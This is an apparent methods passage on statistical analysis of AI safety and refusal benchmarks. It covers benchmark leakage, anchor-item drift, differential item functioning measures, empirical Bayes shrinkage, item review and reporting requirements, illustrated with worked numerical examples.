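Memorisation affects hard anchors most. If 60% of the models have memorised an item that models would otherwise pass 10% of the time, its pass rate rises to 64%, a shift of 2.8 logits. For an item that they would otherwise pass 90% of the time, the pass rate rises to 96%, a shift of only 1 logit.

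The formula also implies that ability matters less on a leaked item, and there is some evidence for this. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that items whose content had appeared online had lower difficulty and discrimination. In IRT models with a minimum chance of passing, $m$ would raise that minimum. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found unusually high minimums on many benchmark items and treats them as a possible sign of leakage, though items that are easy to guess would also have high minimums.

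### Why leakage is hard to detect

Leaks make items easier and almost never harder, and this one-directional pattern makes the robust screen fail in the same way as the MultiJail method. Suppose six of the eight anchors had leaked and the shifts were −1.4, −1.3, −1.2, −1.2, −1.1, −1.1, 0 and 0.1. The median is −1.15, and 0.74 times the IQR is 0.52. The two unleaked anchors score 2.2 and 2.4, so at the 1.96 cutoff the screen flags them and passes all six leaked ones. Dropping the flagged anchors would change the linking shift from −0.9 to −1.2 and make the new models look even more able.

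Evaluators rarely know which models saw the items, so they usually can't run the natural DIF test, which compares models that saw them with models that didn't. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a model's training date is a poor substitute for this information, because newer models are both more likely to have seen the items and more capable.

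The paper instead compares each item's original wording with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that memorised the published text should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should do equally well on both. Rewording can itself change an item's difficulty, so the comparison also needs models trained before the item was published. For example, if those models pass the original 60% of the time and the paraphrase 55%, the wording accounts for a gap of 0.2 logits. If newer models pass them 85% and 70% of the time, their gap is 0.9 logits, and the extra 0.7 suggests leakage. The comparison will not detect a model that learned the answer itself from an online discussion of the question.

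### Reruns, regrading and secret items

Retesting old models provides a check that human testing doesn't have, because a model with fixed weights keeps exactly the same ability, while students learn between exams. If an old model's results on the anchors change, something in the test must have changed. The model also can't have learned items that leaked after its training ended. The table shows what each cause of drift would do in three checks.

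| Cause | Old models rerun with the new set-up | Old answers graded by the new grader | New models on public and secret items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | No change | No change | Public items become easier relative to secret ones |
| Changed grader | Results shift | Results shift | Both sets shift |
| Changed prompts or tools | Results shift | No change | Both sets shift |

Rerunning old models gives paired results, so it can detect fairly small changes across a whole anchor set. Suppose 16 old models answer 40 anchors again and 10% of the 640 results differ from the first round. If 41 of those 64 changes are gains and 23 are losses, McNemar's test is significant at the 5% level, although the overall pass rate has risen by only about 3 percentage points. The test assumes that the changes are independent, which related models may violate. The analyst also needs open-weight models or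 fixed versions, because hosted models can change without notice, as the reruns in the biology evaluation suggest.

Old models can also replace the anchors. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answers every item in a benchmark, so the models link the separately fitted parts of the test. Between rounds, an evaluator can write new items and have the old models answer them. The old models' known abilities place the new items on the old scale, so the new models need to answer only the new items. Leaks of old items then no longer matter, but the new items must still function the same way for both generations of models.

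Secret items serve the same purpose if the evaluator includes some in the first round and keeps them private. They can't have leaked through publication, so the analyst can choose them as anchors without looking at the responses. With 16 models per round, 20 public anchors and 20 secret ones, the difference between the two sets' mean shifts has a standard error of about 0.22 logits. This gives 80% power to detect an average drift of 0.6 logits in the public anchors, whereas a single anchor would have to drift by 2.0 logits to be detected with the same power. These figures again assume independent errors. The secret items need to cover the same content as the public ones, and the evaluator should replace them from time to time, because testing a hosted model sends the prompts to its developer.

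### When to drop an anchor

Huynh and Meyer describe the rule South Carolina used for its state tests. The analyst keeps every anchor if the two sets of difficulties have a correlation of at least 0.95 and the ratio of their standard deviations is between 0.9 and 1.1. Otherwise, the analyst removes anchors one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest robust z, until both conditions hold or 20% of the anchors are gone.

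The correlation condition is unsuitable for small groups of models. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.8 even without drift. The rule would then usually discard a fifth of the anchors, although none had drifted. Raising the expected correlation to 0.95 would take about 76 models per round with pass rates near 50%.

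The 20% limit is still useful because dropping anchors has a drawback. Li (2012) warns in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve* that removing drifted anchors may leave a set that no longer resembles a small version of the whole test. For instance, an evaluator who drops every cybercrime anchor can no longer tell whether the new models' overall tendency to refuse has changed or only their handling of the other topics.

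For evaluations with a few dozen models, a workable rule is the following:

1. Drop any anchor with a confirmed leak, or with a change in its wording, grading or tools that reruns or regrading show to matter, whatever its robust z.
2. Drop any other anchor only if its robust z is beyond 2.7 and its shift is at least 0.5 logits.
3. If these steps would remove more than 20% of the anchors, or leave a topic without any, do not link the rounds through the remaining ones. Use secret items or rerun old models on new items instead.
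4. Calculate the linking shift with and without the dropped anchors, and report both.

The analyst should set these limits before the second round. With 16 models in each round, a robust z of 2.7 corresponds to a shift of about 1.9 logits, so the second step will remove very few anchors. Most decisions about anchors will depend on what the evaluator knows about each item's history. A dropped anchor can stay in the test, with its difficulty estimated separately in each round.

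## Judging flagged items and reporting them

Before deciding what to do with a flagged item, the analyst needs to know how large the difference between the groups is and what caused it.

### Measures of size

Educational testing usually expresses the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio on the delta scale:

$$\Delta_{MH}=-2.35\,\ln(\text{OR}_{MH}).$$

A negative value means that the item favours the reference group, whose odds are in the numerator. Absolute values below 1.0 are class A (negligible), those from 1.0 to 1.5 are class B (moderate), and those above 1.5 are class C (large). The limits equal 0.43 and 0.64 logits. If the reference group passes an item half the time, an equally able group passes it 39% of the time at the lower limit and 35% at the upper one.

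Logistic regression has its own measure, the change in Nagelkerke's R² when the group is added to a regression that already includes the matching score. Nagelkerke's R² rescales the improvement in log-likelihood over a regression without predictors, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The easiest measure to explain to readers is the difference in pass probability between matched models, averaged over the ability bands.

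The table applies all three to the 24-model example, in which nine of family A's 12 models and five of family B's passed.

| Measure | Value in the example | Older limits | Limits proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (without sign) | 4.3 | 1.0 and 1.5 | Unchanged |
| Change in R² | 0.15 | 0.035 and 0.07 | 0.010 and 0.021 |
| Average difference in pass probability | 0.33 | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.084 and 0.116 |

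The older limits often disagree. An even earlier pair for R² was 0.13 and 0.26, so a change of 0.10 was negligible by those limits but large by the later ones. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková tried to make the classes consistent. They simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test design and DIF, 1,000 times each. They kept the delta limits and used regression to find the matching values of the other measures. With the older limits, R² classified only 27% of items with uniform DIF correctly. The new limits raised this to 63%, close to delta's 59%.

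Even with the new limits, different measures can put the same item in different classes. Cichrová and colleagues applied the limits to a health survey of 180,553 adolescents, comparing 11-year-olds with 15-year-olds. A question about sleep difficulties had large DIF by delta, moderate DIF by R² and negligible DIF by the average difference in probability. An analyst should therefore choose one measure in advance and report both its value and the resulting class.

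### Why the limits do not transfer to AI models

The classes are meant for samples large enough to give stable estimates. With groups of 21 and 11 models and pass rates near 50%, chance alone would put about 39% of items without DIF in class C. Also requiring significance reduces false flags, but those that remain still look large, because only a large estimate can be significant in a small sample. In the simulations with samples of up to 200, about four out of five false flags fell in the large class. With samples of 10,000, almost all false flags were negligible.

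Refusal tests add another difficulty, because many models refuse nearly every request, and at such high rates the delta value and the difference in pass probability can disagree. Suppose one developer's models refuse a harmful request 98% of the time, and equally able models from another developer refuse it 96% of the time. The delta value is 1.7, which is class C, but the difference of 2 percentage points is negligible by any of the limits for pass probability. The second developer's models comply twice as often. Whether that matters depends on how much harm complying would do, and limits designed for school exams don't take this into account.

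### Why flagged effects are too large

An item is more likely to pass a cutoff if chance has exaggerated its DIF. The DIF estimates for flagged items are therefore too large on average, and a stricter cutoff increases this bias. The next table uses the large-sample formula for groups of 21 and 11 models, with pass rates near 50% and a Bonferroni correction for 398 items.

| True DIF (logits) | Chance of a flag at the 5% level | Average estimate if flagged | Chance of a flag under Bonferroni | Average estimate if flagged |
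|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 14% | 1.8 | 0.15% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 52% | 2.1 | 3% | 3.1 |
| 2.1 | 80% | 2.4 | 16% | 3.2 |

With a Bonferroni correction, the average estimate for flagged items is just over 3 logits whether the true DIF is 0.64 or 2.1 logits. At these group sizes, the estimate for a flagged item depends more on the significance cutoff than on the item's true DIF.

### Correcting the estimates by shrinkage

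Empirical Bayes shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average, and it uses the spread of all the items' estimates to decide how far. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, applied it to Mantel-Haenszel, assuming that both the estimation errors and the true DIF values are normally distributed. The variance of the estimates is then the variance of the true values, $\omega^2$, plus the squared standard error. Subtracting the squared standard error gives $\omega^2$, and the shrunken estimate is

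$$\hat\delta_{EB}=\bar\delta+\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\text{SE}^2}\left(\hat\delta-\bar\delta\right),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average over all items. The ridge penalty uses the same fraction, but there the analyst chooses $\omega$.

Suppose the estimates for 398 items average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.95 logits, and each has a standard error of 0.74. Then $\omega^2$ is 0.90 − 0.55, or 0.35, and the fraction is 0.39. An estimate of 3.1 logits shrinks to 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.1. The probability that the true DIF exceeds the class C limit is about 89%, so the item probably has large DIF, but much less than 3.1 logits. If the assumptions hold, selecting the largest estimates does not bias their shrunken values, because the formula already accounts for how rare large DIF is.

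Shrinkage is correct on average across items, but it underestimates DIF for the extreme ones. An item with true DIF of 2.1 logits would have a shrunken estimate of 0.8 on average. *Identification of sources of DIF using covariates in patient-reported outcome measures* reports that a lasso method also always underestimated the DIF in its simulations. If the AI models are related, the usual standard error is too small, so the calculation treats some noise as real DIF and shrinks the estimates too little.

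Zwick and Thayer (2002) found the method "quite promising" in simulated adaptive tests, even with groups averaging only 117 and 40 people. Fidalgo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Bayes Versus Standard Mantel-Haenszel Statistics for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, found that a decision rule based on empirical Bayes estimates had no advantage over ordinary Mantel-Haenszel rules in small samples. These findings are compatible. If all items have the same standard error, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve a test's ability to pick out the items with DIF. An analyst can use an exact or maximum-statistic test to decide which items to flag and shrinkage to estimate the size of their DIF.

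### Reviewing a flagged item

*Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. Reviewers can think of a plausible cause for almost any item, including one flagged by chance. Mixing flagged items with unflagged ones and hiding both the flags and the developers' names from reviewers helps reduce this problem.

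The review should start with the responses, because a model may pass an item for reasons unrelated to what the item measures. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok models appeared safer in some languages only because they had not understood the prompts. They used GPT-4.1 mini to separate genuine refusals from incomprehension and found an incomprehension rate of 2.2%. Correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than 1%.

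The next step is to regrade every response to the item, preferably with a grader from a company whose models are not in the comparison. This is needed even when graders agree well across a whole benchmark, because their disagreements could cluster on one prompt. On a sample of 300 MultiJail responses, for example, two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% to 97% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions, but the remaining disagreements could be concentrated in this way. In the network-intrusion example, regrading three of the second developer's six failures as refusals would raise the p-value from 0.057 to 0.58.

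Rerunning the item with more sampling seeds shows whether a model tends to fail it or failed by chance. The analyst should rerun all 20 models, because six of the seven that failed belong to the second developer, and rerunning only those seven could narrow the gap by chance alone. Changing the prompt's format and wording helps to find the cause. If the difference appears in only one format, the format is probably responsible. If it persists across several rewordings, that suggests the topic is responsible.

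The last check should use models the analyst has not yet tested. With four new models per developer, a single item can reach significance only if the split is perfect (p = 0.03), so several new prompts on the same topic give a better chance of confirming the result.

### Keeping, removing or separating the item

If the cause is a mistranslation or a grading error, it is best to repair the item and rerun it on every model. The alternative is to remove the item, but Wallin and Huang note that this can reduce the test's coverage of its subject. An IRT analysis can also keep the item and give it a separate difficulty in each group. The item then still helps rank models from the same developer, but it no longer contributes to the comparison between developers.

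These choices can determine which developer scores higher. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests, and the five about network intrusion all show DIF. Developer A's models refuse 81 requests on average and developer B's refuse 80.

| Items scored | Developer A refuses | Developer B refuses | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 81.0% | 80.0% | A by 1.0 point |
| 95 without network intrusion | 80.5% | 82.1% | B by 1.6 points |
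| 5 on network intrusion | 90% | 40% | A by 50 points |

Removing the five items reverses the order. Giving them separate difficulties has the same effect, because the other 95 items then determine the comparison. If those items are equally hard, developer B is ahead by about 0.1 logits.

Removing an item from a school exam can protect students from a question that disadvantages them for an irrelevant reason. But a hazard evaluation should often measure what a developer has trained its models to refuse. Developer B's models comply with three out of five intrusion requests, and removing those requests moves developer B into first place. A rule that deletes every item with DIF would remove from the test the hazards that developers handle most differently.

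If the review finds no error in a hazard item, the analyst should keep it, report its category separately, and give the overall comparison with and without it. The analyst should fix the rule for removing items before anyone knows which developer would benefit.

### When no items are flagged

Items may work differently in the two groups even when none are flagged. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found no family-wise flags between 48 closed and 33 open-weight models. Even if those models were independent and the pass rates were near 50%, the 95% interval for the group difference on one item would be the estimate ±0.89 logits. An estimate of zero would therefore be compatible with one group passing 61% of the time and the other 39%.

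An interval shows which differences the data have not ruled out. An equivalence test goes further and asks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The analyst first sets a margin, such as 0.64 logits, and concludes that the item is equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.64 and 0.64. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

Few evaluations have enough models for an individual item to pass such a test. At pass rates near 50%, passing requires more than 50 models per group even if the estimated DIF is exactly zero, and about 170 per group for an 80% chance of passing when there is no DIF. No item in the comparison of closed and open-weight models could pass.

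Equivalence tests are more promising for sets of items than for single items. With groups of 21 and 11 models, a test of the mean DIF across HarmBench's 25 harassment items would have about a 50% chance of showing equivalence if there were no DIF and the items' errors had an average correlation of 0.1. However, DIF in opposite directions cancels in a mean, and Wallin and Huang note that it can cancel in total scores too.

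### What a report must state

Stewart and colleagues list all 81 models and link to their code and the public data, which makes their audit unusually easy to check. Their tables still leave out which developer each flagged item favours. For others to check a DIF analysis, the report needs to state:

- the exact version of every model, the date of each run, the sampling settings, the number of seeds, and any known shared base models
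- how the analyst formed the groups, and which choices came before the results
- the pass rule, the grader and its version, the treatment of missing answers, and the items dropped
- the matching score or anchor items, the ability bands, and the number of models from each group in each band
- the test, the software and its version, the treatment of empty cells, and the strength of any penalty
- the number of tests, including those for groupings that produced no flags, and how the analyst set the cutoff
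- for every item, flagged or not, the passes and failures in each group, the size and direction of the DIF, and an interval
- the smallest difference the study could have detected, and the margin for any claim of equivalence
- what the review of each flagged item found, what the analyst did with the item, and the group comparison with and without it
- where to find the response matrix and the code, or, if hazardous prompts must stay private, who can inspect them and how
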